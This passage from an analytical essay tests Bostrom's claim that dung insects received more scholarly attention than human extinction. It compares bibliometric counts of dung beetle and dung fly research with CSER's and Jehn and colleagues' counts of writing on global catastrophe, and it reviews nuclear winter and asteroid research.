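Bostrom did not explain why he chose dung beetles, snowboarding and zinc oxalate. The beetle is an obvious successor to the dung fly, but he could have tried many other topics and kept the ones that made his point. That would not make the Scopus counts wrong. But three examples chosen by someone who wants to show a contrast are not a fair sample of trivial subjects, so they are weak evidence that extinction receives less attention than such subjects in general.

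How trivial the chart's other topics are is also debatable. Much of the research on snowboarding is by doctors studying injuries, and zinc oxalate can be used to make zinc oxide, which has many industrial uses. Bostrom called these topics less important than existential risk, which is a modest claim if one accepts his view of the stakes. But the comparison is funny only if the topics also sound worthless. That may be why Popular Science left out zinc oxalate, which does not sound especially silly, when it repeated the comparison. The magazine's writer also did not mention Scopus or the exact search phrases, so readers could not tell that the chart compared the number of matches for each phrase.

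The size of the gap depends even more on the choice of comparison. Bostrom and Sandberg also told a magazine writer that papers on Coleoptera outnumbered papers on "human extinction" by orders of magnitude. The writer invited readers to confirm this on Google Scholar, which gave 245,000 results for "coleoptera" and fewer than 1,200 for "human extinction", a ratio of more than 200 to 1. The ratio for dung beetles in the 2019 check was about 4 to 1. The searches are from different dates and cover different periods, but most of the difference surely comes from the subject. Coleoptera is the order that contains all beetles, with some 400,000 named species, including many serious crop pests. Entomologists also usually put the order's name in their paper titles, which makes the papers easy to find.

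A reader of the 2019 post asked whether dung beetles were unusually popular with researchers, and whether the chart would look less extreme with antelopes or sea urchins. Sea urchins would probably make it look more extreme, since biologists have used them to study how embryos develop for more than a century. But human extinction would have a taller bar than most of the 400,000 beetle species, because there are so few papers on each one.

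## How much research dung flies and dung beetles received

The "dung beetle" bar in Bostrom's chart represented a group that is unusually well studied compared with other beetles. *Innovative Bayesian and Parsimony Phylogeny of Dung Beetles* ranks beetle subfamilies by their citations on Google Scholar and puts Scarabaeinae, the "true" dung beetles, second.

### The 2025 collection

The fullest count of this research comes from *Spatial and temporal trends in dung beetle research*, a study of how the field's topics had changed. Hemmings, Evans and Andrew (2025) searched Scopus and Web of Science, another large index of journal articles, for "dung" together with "beetle", for the names of three subfamilies, and for words beginning "coprophag" (dung-eating) together with "beetle", "scarab" or the start of "Coleoptera". They added a library of articles they had built earlier.

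| Source | Records |
|---|---|
| Web of Science | 3,179 |
| Scopus | 3,140 |
| Existing library | 1,448 |
| All three, before removing duplicates | 7,767 |
| Distinct articles | 4,145 |

The 4,145 articles date from 1933 to January 2024. A broad Scopus search found only 3,140 of them, missing about a quarter. Bostrom's Scopus search for a single phrase must have missed more.

The total of 4,145 comes from a keyword search. Hemmings and colleagues describe removing duplicates but don't mention reading the articles for relevance, so a paper on dung-eating flies that mentions a beetle in its abstract could be included. There are probably few such papers, because most of the 20 topics their text analysis identified are plainly about dung beetles.

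They also printed one subfamily's name as "aphodiidinae" instead of "aphodiinae". If they typed it that way into the databases, they would have missed papers that use only the correct name. This matters less for the years before 2008, because they used the correct spelling to build their library, which runs to 2017.

The scientists included only peer-reviewed articles, which is a bigger problem for those years. In PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer objected to this twice, writing that "a large part of the older papers are missing", along with many old taxonomic books. The scientists replied that the missing items were mostly grey literature (work issued outside normal publishing). The reviewer answered that they were just old and hard to collect. The reviewer is probably right, since the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre was writing about dung beetles in the 19th century.

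Leaving out books also makes a comparison with extinction research less fair. Three of the four works on Bostrom's list of general studies were books, so leaving them out would reduce his list to one paper.

Hemmings and colleagues chart the number of articles per year but do not report how many appeared before 2008. Research on another small group of animals allows a rough estimate. *A bibliometric analysis of research on terrestrial isopods* found 2,946 items on woodlice and their relatives in Web of Science from 1950 to 2020. The yearly number was below ten in the 1950s, passed 20 by 1970, and reached about 60 in the early 2000s and 120 at the end of the 2010s. These rates imply that a little under 60 percent of the items appeared before 2008. If dung beetle research grew in the same way, about half of the 4,145 articles, or roughly 2,000, appeared before 2008, after allowing for the three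 extra years in the beetle collection. The real figure could easily be closer to 1,000, because ecologists became much more interested in dung beetles after 2000.

### How broad the beetle count is

The term "dung beetle" covers about 8,000 described species, and the 2025 collection includes papers on any aspect of them, from the naming of new species to how they navigate. Far fewer papers address narrower questions. *Dung beetle–mammal associations* (Raine and Slade, 2019) found 359 papers on three areas of dung beetle ecology from 1990 to 2018. *Dung beetles increase plant growth*, a 2024 analysis, found 1,397 publications with a keyword search, but only 24 had the data needed to estimate the effect on plants.

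For his doctoral thesis, *The Thermal Games Dung Beetles Play*, Hemmings (2019) reviewed 1,463 papers and found that the most studied species, *Onthophagus taurus*, featured in just 66. If Bostrom had searched for that species instead of dung beetles in general, the bars in his chart might have been about the same height.

A fair comparison would therefore be between everything written about 8,000 species and everything written about the dangers that could end humanity. Papers that discuss human extinction by name are more like papers on a particular question about dung beetles.

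### Why people study dung beetles

Much of the interest comes from farming. Livestock graze on about 26 percent of the world's ice-free land, and most of the nutrients they eat end up in their dung. Beetles that bury the dung return those nutrients to the soil, which helps the grass grow. They also destroy the breeding sites of flies that trouble cattle. *Innovative Bayesian and Parsimony Phylogeny of Dung Beetles* cites an estimate that these services are worth $380 million a year to the US cattle industry.

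Australia has close to 500 native dung beetle species, but they evolved with marsupials, whose droppings are small and often dry. Most of them could not use the large, wet pats that cattle produce. *Filling the Spring Gap in Southern Australia* explains that the dung piled up, fouled the pasture, polluted water and became a breeding site for bush flies and biting buffalo flies. Since 1968 Australia has released 44 foreign beetle species, mostly from Africa and Europe, and 23 have established themselves.

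This took a lot of research. *Do climate envelope models transfer?* draws on records of 4,786 releases between 1969 and 1984. Scientists went back to most of the sites to see whether the beetles had survived. On average, their last visit was a little over four years after the release. They also had to learn how the beetles nest and breed. Hemmings and colleagues think this programme helps explain why nesting behaviour was among the most popular topics until the 1990s.

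Veterinary drugs were an even more popular topic from the 1970s to the 1990s. Farmers treat cattle and sheep for parasites with drugs such as ivermectin. Some of the drug passes into the dung and can kill or stunt the beetles that feed on it. Researchers wanted to know which drugs did this and how badly, since losing the beetles might leave pastures covered in dung.

Ecologists also use dung beetles as indicators of ecosystem health. They are cheap to trap, live almost everywhere, and depend on mammals, so a change in a forest's beetles can indicate a change in its mammals. But this work became prominent fairly late. "Ecosystem function" emerged as a topic only in the 2000s, then became the most common one in the collection. When Bostrom made his dung fly remark in 2001, the dung beetle literature was still much more about farming and basic biology.

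### The dung fly before 2002

Bostrom did not say which species of dung fly he meant, but it was most likely the yellow dung fly, *Scathophaga stercoraria*. It is one of the most common insects on cow dung in north-central Europe and by far the best known to scientists. Nobody seems to have published a count of the research on it, but the history of that research is well documented.

Blanckenhorn, Pemberton and colleagues (2010) write in *A Review of the Natural History and Laboratory Culture Methods* that scientists first took an interest in the fly early in the 20th century, because it eats other insects and might have helped to control livestock pests. The work that made it famous began in 1965, when Geoffrey Parker started a doctorate on its mating behaviour at Bristol University. In *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications* (2021), Parker calls his subject a "rather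 squalid topic".

Male dung flies gather at fresh cow dung, where females come to lay their eggs. After mating, the male stays on top of the female while she lays, and fights off other males. Parker wondered why the male did not leave at once to look for another mate. He irradiated some males so that their sperm could still fertilise eggs but the eggs would not hatch. When a female had mated with an irradiated male and a normal one, the share of her eggs that hatched showed how many each had fertilised. On average, the last male to mate fertilised more than 80 percent of her remaining eggs. A male who left early would therefore probably lose most of them to the next male, and Parker calculated that guarding was worth the time.

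The same reasoning predicts how long mating should last. A male fertilises more eggs the longer he mates, but each extra minute adds fewer, and he could spend that time looking for another female. In one simple model, the best compromise is 42 minutes, and real flies mate for about 36.

In 1970 Parker generalised from the dung fly to other insects. Biologists had mostly thought that competition between males ended when one mated. Parker argued that it continues inside the female, between the sperm of different males, and that this explains a lot of otherwise puzzling behaviour. Few people took notice for almost ten years, but sperm competition has since become a large field. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) traces the field back to the dung fly work, though Parker co-wrote it. *Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa*, a 2026 review, calls his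 idea a significant advance.

The reference list in the review by Simmons and colleagues has 30 titles from 2001 or earlier that name the fly, nine of them by Parker alone between 1970 and 1974. The full number must be higher, because the review is about mating and sperm competition, and other researchers had studied the fly's feeding, growth and response to temperature. Hosken (2003) wrote in *Sperm competitiveness and offspring quality* that sperm competition had been "extensively studied in this species", which fairly describes the research when Bostrom was writing.

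These 30 papers are enough to make the remark true if it covers only general studies of humanity's survival. Bostrom later listed four such studies, and only Leslie's book and Bostrom's own paper existed in early 2002. Even if he had overlooked a dozen others, there would still have been more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly. The remark is false if research on nuclear war also counts.

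### Whether the insects are trivial

Research on dung insects has practical and scientific value. Dung beetles save farmers money, and *Genetic and Phenotypic Divergence in a Dung Beetle* describes the Australian introductions as among the greatest successes of their kind. It also notes that *Onthophagus* beetles have become model organisms, species that biologists study to answer general questions, such as how animals adapt to new environments. The yellow dung fly has been a model organism for longer. By 2010 it was also an internationally approved test species for drug residues in dung, and Blanckenhorn and colleagues expected regulators to require such tests before registering new veterinary drugs.

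So the comparison is a poor example of scholars wasting their time. It also shows how hard it is to tell in advance which research will prove trivial. In 1970 Parker himself doubted how useful his paper on sperm competition would be, and a sensible funder choosing between topics in 1965 might well have turned down research on dung flies.

Some of these defences are weaker than they look. The $380 million is the value of the work beetles do, and most of them would do it without any research. Australia is a better example, because research helped to introduce the beetles there. Parker also suspects that biology would have reached much the same point without him, since "others would have taken the initiative". If so, his work brought the discovery forward by some years, which is worth less than the whole field that followed.

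Bostrom also claimed only that such subjects matter less than human survival, which is easy to accept even for someone who admires Parker's work and counts the insects' full economic value. American dung beetles provide services worth $380 million a year. At that rate, they would need about 26,000 years to provide $10 trillion worth, the amount of damage that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe.

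The comparison of quantities also holds without dung beetles. About 60 items a year on woodlice and their relatives were appearing in the early 2000s, while Jehn and colleagues found only about 10 a year on existential and global catastrophic risk as late as 2010. Their search probably missed a larger share of its subject than the woodlice search did. Still, a few dozen papers a year is ordinary for a small zoological specialism, and research explicitly labelled as being about humanity's survival had not reached that level.

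## Systematic counts of writing on extinction and global catastrophe

Bostrom's chart and the 2019 check both relied on a few search phrases, and neither had a stated rule for which papers were relevant. Two later studies were more careful. At CSER, volunteers read thousands of abstracts and voted on their relevance. Jehn and colleagues searched for the field's two names for its subject, then grouped the results by the works they cite. The two studies counted different things, which explains most of the large gap between their figures for the years around 2008. CSER's figures imply about 86 relevant publications in 2007 alone, while Jehn and colleagues found only about 10 in 2010.

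### How CSER built its bibliography

Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, describe how they compiled CSER's bibliography, the Existential Risk Research Assessment. Their chapter reprints a 2020 article from the journal *Futures*, and its figures go up to 31 August 2018.

By that date, their Scopus search had found 12,635 publications. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for 29 phrases, and reference lists for eight of those phrases, including "human extinction" and "existential risk". A paper could get into the database just by citing a work with one of those eight phrases in its title. Searching reference lists helps little in finding older papers. A 1985 paper could not have cited Leslie's book or Bostrom's 2002 article, so the search would usually find it only through its own title, abstract or keywords,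 and Scopus may not have the abstract.

Even so, the 29 phrases suit the years before 2008 better than Bostrom's single phrase does, because they include older expressions such as "doomsday", "human survival" and "end of civilization". But none of them contains "mankind", which Parfit used in 1984 and which was very common in earlier decades.

Such broad phrases also find many irrelevant papers. In the report *Concept Mapping for CSER's "TERRA" Project*, Haselwimmer (2020) placed abstracts with similar wording close together on a map. One region held 1,050 articles, mostly on cell biology and cancer, and none had been judged relevant by two readers. A major cause of these irrelevant results was the search phrase "survival of human", which medical researchers use in writing about the survival of human cells.

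Shackelford and colleagues then recruited volunteers to sort the results, using Facebook, Twitter, CSER's website and a conference workshop. Anyone could take part, and they offered co-authorship to those who assessed at least 500 publications. Fifty-one people assessed at least one publication, and 19 of them, including eight from CSER, assessed at least 500.

The volunteers saw titles and abstracts in random order and counted a publication as relevant only if it was explicitly about a global catastrophe, meaning one with roughly 10 million deaths or more. An estimate of the damage from a nuclear winter is relevant, and so is a philosophical argument about the value of the future lives that extinction would prevent. A paper on insurance is relevant only if it concerns a global disaster and the loss of lives, not money.

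The volunteers got through 10,001 publications, or 79 percent of the database. At least one person judged 2,313 of them relevant.

### One vote or two

The count of 2,313 publications is too high to treat as the size of the field, because a single reader's opinion was enough to include a publication. Shackelford and colleagues also told readers to skip a publication if they were uncertain about it and to lean towards including it if they were ambivalent. This makes sense for a bibliography, where a missing paper does more harm than an extra one.

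At least two people read 5,961 of the publications. Of these, 1,722 got at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 got two or more. Applying the different rates to the whole database gives very different sizes for the field:

| Rule | Share judged relevant | Estimate for all 12,635 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vote, among everything anyone read | 23% | 2,900 |
| At least one vote, among publications with two or more readers | 29% | 3,650 |
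| At least two votes, among publications with two or more readers | 11% | 1,330 |

The last two estimates are probably somewhat high. Each month, CSER emails volunteers a list of new publications that its software predicts will be relevant and asks them to assess these. Publications that several volunteers have assessed are therefore probably relevant more often than others.

Another weakness of the one-vote rule is that the count can only rise as more people read. Among the 4,040 publications with a single reader, about 15 percent received a vote for relevance. Among those with more readers, 29 percent received at least one. The monthly emails explain some of the difference, but each extra reader also adds another chance of a mistaken vote. If a hundred people read every abstract, the bibliography would include most borderline papers and many plainly irrelevant ones.

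Shackelford and colleagues also measured how far readers agreed about relevance, on a scale from 50 percent for an even split to 100 percent for a unanimous verdict. Publications with at least one vote for relevance averaged only 56 percent, so readers were split roughly evenly on a typical paper in the bibliography. The average for all publications with two or more readers was 87 percent, mainly because readers unanimously rejected 4,239 of them.

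Readers agreed most about biotechnology, at 74 percent. Their agreement was also above average on AI, climate change, natural disease and dangers from space, but average or lower on war and terrorism, ecosystem failure and geological disasters. The choice between one vote and two therefore probably affects a count of Cold War literature more than a count of papers on AI. Shackelford and colleagues caution that their volunteers may not be typical of researchers in the field.

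CSER's *All publications*, the public list of everything with at least one vote, shows roughly what the looser rule includes. Many of its entries from before 2008 clearly belong there. In 1991 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng asked how cautious people should be about measures that might destroy them. Leslie published articles in 1993 and 1994 on the doomsday argument, an attempt to infer from our place in human history how soon humanity is likely to end. The philosopher Elliott Sober criticised the argument in 2003. In 2006 the journal *Futures* published a costed plan for reducing global risks.

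CSER's own rule excludes geological evidence of past asteroid impacts, but the list contains a 1992 article on the record of impact craters on Earth. It also includes an article on cytomegalovirus, a common virus, and another on how shock waves cause massive stars to form. Haselwimmer also found several articles that single readers had wrongly marked as relevant. Two votes are therefore a better guide than one to what informed readers would accept, although two readers can make the same mistake.

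### What the software adds

Shackelford and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict which publications readers would consider relevant. They used 80 percent of the assessed abstracts for training and the rest for testing, and set the network to three levels of strictness. CSER's *Machine Learning*, a page on the project's website, gives the results of another run.

| Setting | Recall, August 2018 | Precision, August 2018 | Recall, website | Precision, website |
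|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 95% | 21% |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 76% | 34% |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 50% | 42% |

At the most generous setting, the network found nearly all the relevant publications, but about three-quarters of its selections were irrelevant. At the strictest setting, it missed half of the relevant publications, and half or more of its selections were still irrelevant. This is presumably partly because the network learned from people who often disagreed with each other.

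The network recognised 96 percent of the relevant publications that the Scopus search had found. The search may have missed any number of others, so nobody can use this figure to estimate the size of the whole literature. The network also has no effect on the bibliography's count for earlier years, because CSER adds a publication only after a person has assessed it.

The network provides a rough check on the size of the field. On 28 August 2018, nobody had yet read 2,758 of the publications. About 303 of these would be relevant if the rate were 11 percent, as the two-vote rule suggests, and more than 600 at the one-vote rate of 23 percent. At its most inclusive setting, the network picked out 1,258, of which about 305 should be relevant at 24 percent precision. This is close to the two-vote estimate, but Shackelford and colleagues do not explain how they labelled publications on which readers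 disagreed. If they used a strict standard, the network's result would be close to that estimate for that reason.

### How many publications there were in 2007

The most useful evidence about the period before 2008 is a graph of publications per year from 1978 to 2017. Shackelford and colleagues fitted a curve to the publications with at least one vote and printed its equation:

relevant publications = 0.04247 × year² − 166.197714 × year + 162,574

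For 2007, this gives about 86. The result is sensitive to rounding because the printed 0.04247 is multiplied by the square of 2007, which is about four million. The unrounded value could be anything from 0.042465 to 0.042475, and that alone could change the result by up to about 20 in either direction.

If the curve was fitted by ordinary least squares, the usual method, its values for the 40 years from 1978 to 2017 must add up to the actual number of relevant publications in those years. The printed equation gives a total of about 2,212. Readers found 2,313 relevant publications altogether, which leaves about 100 for 2018 and the years before 1978. That is plausible, since the curve would predict about 90 for the first eight months of 2018.

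Rounding would shift every year's figure by almost the same amount. If the true values were all 20 higher, they would total about 3,000, which is more than readers found. If they were all 20 lower, the curve would give minus 22 publications for 1978, and about 900 of the relevant publications would have to fall outside the 40 years. So rounding probably changes the figure for 2007 by only a few publications.

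The shape of the curve is a bigger problem, because such a simple curve cannot follow the rapid increase in publications after 2000 and rapid decrease after 2010 that Shackelford and colleagues describe. They do not specify whether they mean all publications or only the relevant ones. If the relevant ones followed the same pattern, 2007 was part of the peak and the real number for that year was probably above 86, while the numbers for some earlier years were probably below the curve.

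They also describe the growth as exponential, but the equation is quadratic. It implies that the number of relevant publications grew by only about 4 percent a year between 2007 and 2017.

Adding up the curve's values for 1978 to 2007 gives a rough total of 1,100. This total needs scaling up, because readers had assessed only 79 percent of the database. But requiring two votes would remove most of it, because only 36 percent of the publications with one vote and at least two readers got a second vote.

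| | 2007 | 1978 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vote, publications read by August 2018 | 86 | 1,100 |
| At least one vote, scaled up for unread publications | 110 | 1,400 |
| At least two votes, scaled up for unread publications | 40 | 500 |

These are estimates from a fitted curve, and the two-vote figures also assume that readers disagreed as much about older publications as about recent ones. Even the strictest estimate is about 500 publications in 30 years, which still rules out the idea that almost nobody wrote explicitly about global catastrophe before 2008. That estimate also leaves out most books. Shackelford and colleagues give Rees's *Our Final Century* as an example of one missing from Scopus.

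A second curve covers all the publications in the graph. Together, the two curves imply that about a third of the publications from 1990 were relevant, compared with a quarter in 2007 and a fifth in 2017. Because the share of irrelevant papers rose, a raw keyword count would exaggerate how fast the subject has grown.

### Searching for terms that did not exist

Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex for only the phrases "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" because they wanted to see how the community that uses those terms had developed. They acknowledge that the literature relevant to such risks is much larger.

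Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and the other search term spread only from 2008, so searching for them was bound to find almost no earlier work. Similarly, a search of 1916 newspapers for "World War I" would find almost nothing, even though they covered the war extensively. The few older documents that contain "existential risk" probably use it in another sense.

New terms also take time to spread. Four years after Bostrom's paper, the 2006 plan in *Futures* used the term "global risks". In a 2004 article on the possible end of the universe, a group of physicists called it "cosmic doomsday". Both are in CSER's bibliography, but Jehn and colleagues would have found them only if one of the two phrases they searched for appeared elsewhere in the text.

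One of the referees for Jehn and colleagues asked for a fuller history that would include the warnings of atomic scientists after 1945, the campaigns of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and Isaac Asimov's book *A Choice of Catastrophes*, "even if these people were not using the terms". Jehn and colleagues added all three to the published version.

The referee called Asimov's 1979 book the first nonfiction work on the topic. If that is right, it weakens the publisher's claim that Leslie's 1996 book was the first comprehensive survey. Bostrom also left Asimov out in 2006, when he described four works as nearly everything people had done on human survival. A search for either modern term would not find Asimov's book.

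Jehn and colleagues then narrowed their 3,437 search results in a way that probably removed some older work too. They used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same sources, and grouped similar documents into clusters. They dropped very small clusters and documents that shared at most one reference with the main group. They looked at titles and abstracts and voted on whole clusters, excluding eight that most of them considered irrelevant. They later removed three more, which left 1,105 documents for the main review.

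About half of the original results had no connection to the main group. Some were irrelevant, but others were books or had missing or incorrect reference lists in OpenAlex. Early papers are especially likely to be dropped, because their authors could not cite the works that later became standard. Jehn and colleagues checked the unconnected documents by hand and discussed the important ones, but did not include them in the graph of documents per year.

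The figures of about 10 documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023 come from that graph. The graph still includes some documents that mention the terms only in passing. It also depends on the researchers' judgement, and another referee doubted that anyone repeating the study would get exactly the same results.

The fifteenfold rise in 13 years partly reflects the formation of a new field, since several research institutes opened between 2005 and 2012. But some of the rise must come from people adopting new names for work they would have done anyway. Jehn and colleagues write that CSER's data show the same overall trend. That is hard to reconcile with the rapid decrease after 2010 that Shackelford and colleagues reported, unless the decrease was temporary or Jehn and colleagues used a later version of the data.

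### Fitting the two counts together

Much of the gap between the count of 86 publications in 2007 and the count of about 10 in 2010 comes from the rules for inclusion. Requiring a second vote would reduce the 86 to about 30. Restoring the unconnected documents to the 2010 count might raise it to about 20, if half were missing that year, as in the whole collection. Some of the restored documents would be irrelevant, however.

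Differences in vocabulary can easily explain the rest of the gap. CSER's volunteers could count articles on doomsday or human survival, whereas Jehn and colleagues counted only publications containing one of two phrases that were still fairly new. The choice of database does not explain the gap, because Jehn and colleagues used OpenAlex, which covers more works than Scopus and let them search the full text of some. They should therefore have found more publications if authors had been using those phrases.

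One study therefore suggests that only a handful of publications a year just before 2008 belonged to a field that called its subject existential or global catastrophic risk. The other suggests that several dozen a year, and perhaps over a hundred, were explicitly about global catastrophe, whatever term they used. No newer systematic count seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### CSER's answer to the dung beetle claim

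Shackelford and colleagues responded directly to Bostrom's chart, replying that the literature on existential risks is "voluminous" and growing exponentially.

This does not refute the chart, because they did not count papers on dung beetles, and a literature can be large and still be smaller than another. They also looked at every global catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths, whereas the chart used the phrase "human extinction". The summary at the start of the reprint mentions the field's "neglected status" and the "overwhelming volume" of relevant research in the same sentence. Both descriptions can be true if neglect means too little research for what is at stake.

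Their data do make a better comparison possible. Hemmings and colleagues found 3,140 dung beetle records in Scopus, about three-quarters of the size of their full collection. If Scopus also has three-quarters of the 1,000 to 2,000 beetle articles that probably appeared before 2008, the comparison looks like this:

| Publications in Scopus | Global catastrophe, one vote | Global catastrophe, two votes | Dung beetles |
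|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 2,900 | 1,330 | 3,140 |
| Before 2008 | 1,400 | 500 | 750 to 1,500 |

The beetle total runs to January 2024, more than five years later than the other totals, which makes it relatively larger. The pre-2008 catastrophe figures start only in 1978, which also slightly lowers them relative to the beetle figures. Under the stricter rule, there were between one and a half and three times as many papers on dung beetles before 2008 as on global catastrophe. Under the looser rule, the two subjects had about the same number of papers, or catastrophe had more.

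Both results are far less dramatic than Bostrom's chart, but neither counts only papers on extinction. Many of CSER's entries concern disasters that would kill millions but leave most people alive. Without those entries, papers on dung beetles would probably outnumber those on catastrophe under both rules.

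## Research on nuclear war, asteroids and disease that the counts leave out

CSER's volunteers accepted only papers that were explicitly about a global catastrophe, and Jehn and colleagues began with papers that used one of two phrases. A lot of research on individual dangers meets neither condition. For example, a physicist can spend years working out how much smoke a burning city produces without mentioning human extinction. Whether such work counts probably matters more to the neglect claim than which database is searched or which insect is used for comparison.

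### What Bostrom conceded

In 2002, besides the "vast literature" on nuclear war, Bostrom mentioned organisations tracking asteroids, physicists checking the safety of their own experiments, and defences against epidemics. By his own account, people were already working on several of the dangers on his list.

Just before the dung fly remark, he called for more research into existential risks, including "detailed studies of particular aspects of specific risks". It is therefore difficult to read the remark as covering only general studies of humanity's survival. If detailed studies count, so does much of what scientists had written about nuclear war.

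By 2013 Bostrom was more careful. In a note to the sentence that his chart illustrates, he wrote that scholarly treatments of existential risk as such, or even of human extinction, "are rare", but that a great deal of academic work bears on individual risks. He was complaining about the lack of work on the general subject, and a large literature on nuclear war does not refute that. (The chart in the journal version has a bar for "star trek" instead of snowboarding.)

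Bostrom also had an answer to the objection that the counts should include research on individual hazards. He feared that any new money would go mostly to "relatively minor risks" that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, at the expense of superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology and totalitarianism. On this view, scholars had chosen dangers that were convenient to study over more important ones. His 2002 ranking of ways that intelligent life might suddenly end fits this argument fairly well, since he put physics accidents eighth out of eleven, natural disease ninth and asteroids tenth. But he put nuclear war second, so he could not dismiss nuclear war research as a distraction.

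### Nuclear winter

The study of nuclear winter began with a 1982 paper by Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who suggested that smoke from burning forests and cities could block sunlight for weeks. In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated how far temperatures would fall. They assumed a pattern of attack, then estimated what would burn, how much smoke would rise and how much sunlight it would absorb. In their main scenario, land temperatures fell to about minus 20°C within a month. Other scientists objected that the model was too simple, partly because it ignored the heat that oceans supply to the land.

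Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) reviewed the research that followed in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*. They found eleven comprehensive studies (those that model the whole sequence from smoke to climate) from the Cold War era, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia. Their full reading list, which also includes policy papers and congressional hearings, has 37 items from 1974 to 1993 and three from 2007.

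The true number of works must be a good deal higher, because Scouras and colleagues deliberately left out most studies of a single step, such as how high smoke rises, and they warn that their list may be incomplete. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited US government programmes for Congress, includes a reading list of 36 works. Only about a third of them are also on the 2024 list.

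Together, the two lists contain about 60 different works up to 1993, twice the 30 titles from 2001 or earlier in the 2020 review of yellow dung fly research. None of these lists was meant as a full count, so they can't show which literature was larger. But they suggest that the literature on a single hazard, studied mostly over one decade, was at least roughly as large as the dung fly literature in Bostrom's comparison.

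Keyword counts could easily miss nearly all of this research. None of the 40 titles from before 2008 on the 2024 list contains "human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Even a search for "nuclear winter" would miss some of it. According to GAO, the US Defense Department avoided the term in its 1985 report to Congress and wrote instead about the potential effects of nuclear war on the climate or atmosphere.

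Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* describes more than four decades of such research, but the 2024 list has nothing from 1994 to 2006. Scouras and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the end of the Cold War, although the scientific questions remained open. Leslie's complaint and Bostrom's dung fly remark both date from this period. Bostrom mentioned nuclear winter in his 2002 paper and wrote that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war were not well known, but none of his 104 numbered references is a study of nuclear winter. He may have seen no need to cite any, but he could also easily have overlooked a literature to which little had been added for almost a decade.

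### What governments spent on it

The US government spent about $3.5 million on nuclear winter research in the 1985 fiscal year and budgeted $5.5 million for 1986, according to GAO. The two-year total of $9 million is about $17 million in 2006 prices.

In 2006 Bostrom wrote that humanity had not invested even a few million dollars to improve its thinking about how to survive. If research on nuclear winter counts, this was false, because one country had spent at least that much on it twenty years earlier. His claim is more plausible for general research on existential risk. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, he wrote that a million dollars could make "a vast difference" to the amount of research on existential risks. A million dollars could hardly have made such a difference to a field that included everything governments spent on nuclear weapons and disease.

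Nuclear winter research received millions of dollars, but the hazard could still have been neglected relative to its stakes. Some of the scientists involved thought the budget was too small. GAO reported that the officials and scientists who planned the 1986 programme had considered spending up to $14 million that year. The three agencies that paid for the research took the money from their other activities. Observing a single large fire could cost $400,000 to $1 million, and some scientists doubted the budget could support useful work of this kind.

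The agencies also spent very little on studying how many people would live through the cold that a nuclear war might cause, which is the question that matters most for extinction. Of the $3.5 million for 1985, about $1.75 million went to modelling the atmosphere and $1.45 million to research on fires, which helped to show how cold it might get. Only $50,000, or 1.4 percent, went to "impact studies", which presumably covered effects on crops, ecosystems and people. The 1986 programme did not include biological effects, which White House science officials considered secondary.

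### Nuclear research that asked about extinction

Some scientists asked whether nuclear war could kill everyone. In 1983, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues published *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* in the same issue of *Science* as the first temperature calculations. They concluded that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or lower, and that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded". A fuller version of the abstract, in the US Department of Energy's record of the paper, presents this as the consensus of a scientific meeting.

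Sagan (1983) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that, counting future people, extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed "only" hundreds of millions. He assumed that the population would stay the same, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last ten million years, which is typical of a successful species. On those assumptions, about 500 trillion people are yet to be born. Thirty years later, Bostrom made a similar appeal to the "quadrillions of happy people" who might live in the future.

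Other scholars described disasters well short of extinction. In a 1979 study excerpted in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote that nobody knew how to estimate the chance that industrial civilization would collapse in the areas attacked. It did not discuss the end of humanity in that passage. Mark Harwell, who worked on an 859-page study of the effects of nuclear war, told reporters that the famines in Ethiopia and Sudan were a better picture of the aftermath than Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

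The research that resumed in 2007 was also mostly about smaller disasters. Two of the three papers that year were about regional wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. The researchers found that such a war could cool the world by 1.25°C and reduce rainfall by 10 percent for years. That would be a global catastrophe, but Bostrom had explicitly excluded it from existential risk. The third paper was about a war fought with arsenals the size of America's and Russia's, for which the researchers found cooling of 7 to 8°C.

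### Asteroids and particle accelerators

Research on asteroids is older than the study of existential risk. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk*, an international centre for recording asteroid positions opened in 1947, and in 1960 the geologist Eugene Shoemaker proved that impacts had made some of the Earth's craters. In 2002 Bostrom cited a review of the impact hazard and a NASA institute's study on protecting the Earth.

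Searching for asteroids reduces the estimated risk of extinction even when the astronomers never write about extinction, and it has changed the estimate more than most essays on the subject have. Bostrom thought an asteroid would have to be more than a kilometre across to kill everyone, and probably at least three kilometres. He reported that one larger than a kilometre hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, which is a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have now tracked about 95 percent of the asteroids of that size. If none of those will hit the Earth in the next century, only the remaining 5 percent are a threat, and the chance of an impact falls to about 1 in 100,000.

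In 2006, Bostrom counted NASA's mapping of large asteroids as reducing the risk, so it would be odd not to count the research behind that mapping as research on the risk. The case for counting research on asteroids too small to threaten everyone is weaker.

By contrast, there are very few papers on physics accidents, but nearly all of them are about events that would cause human extinction. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, Robert Oppenheimer ordered a study of whether the explosion could start a chain of nuclear reactions through the whole atmosphere. Bostrom thinks the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of the risk of human extinction.

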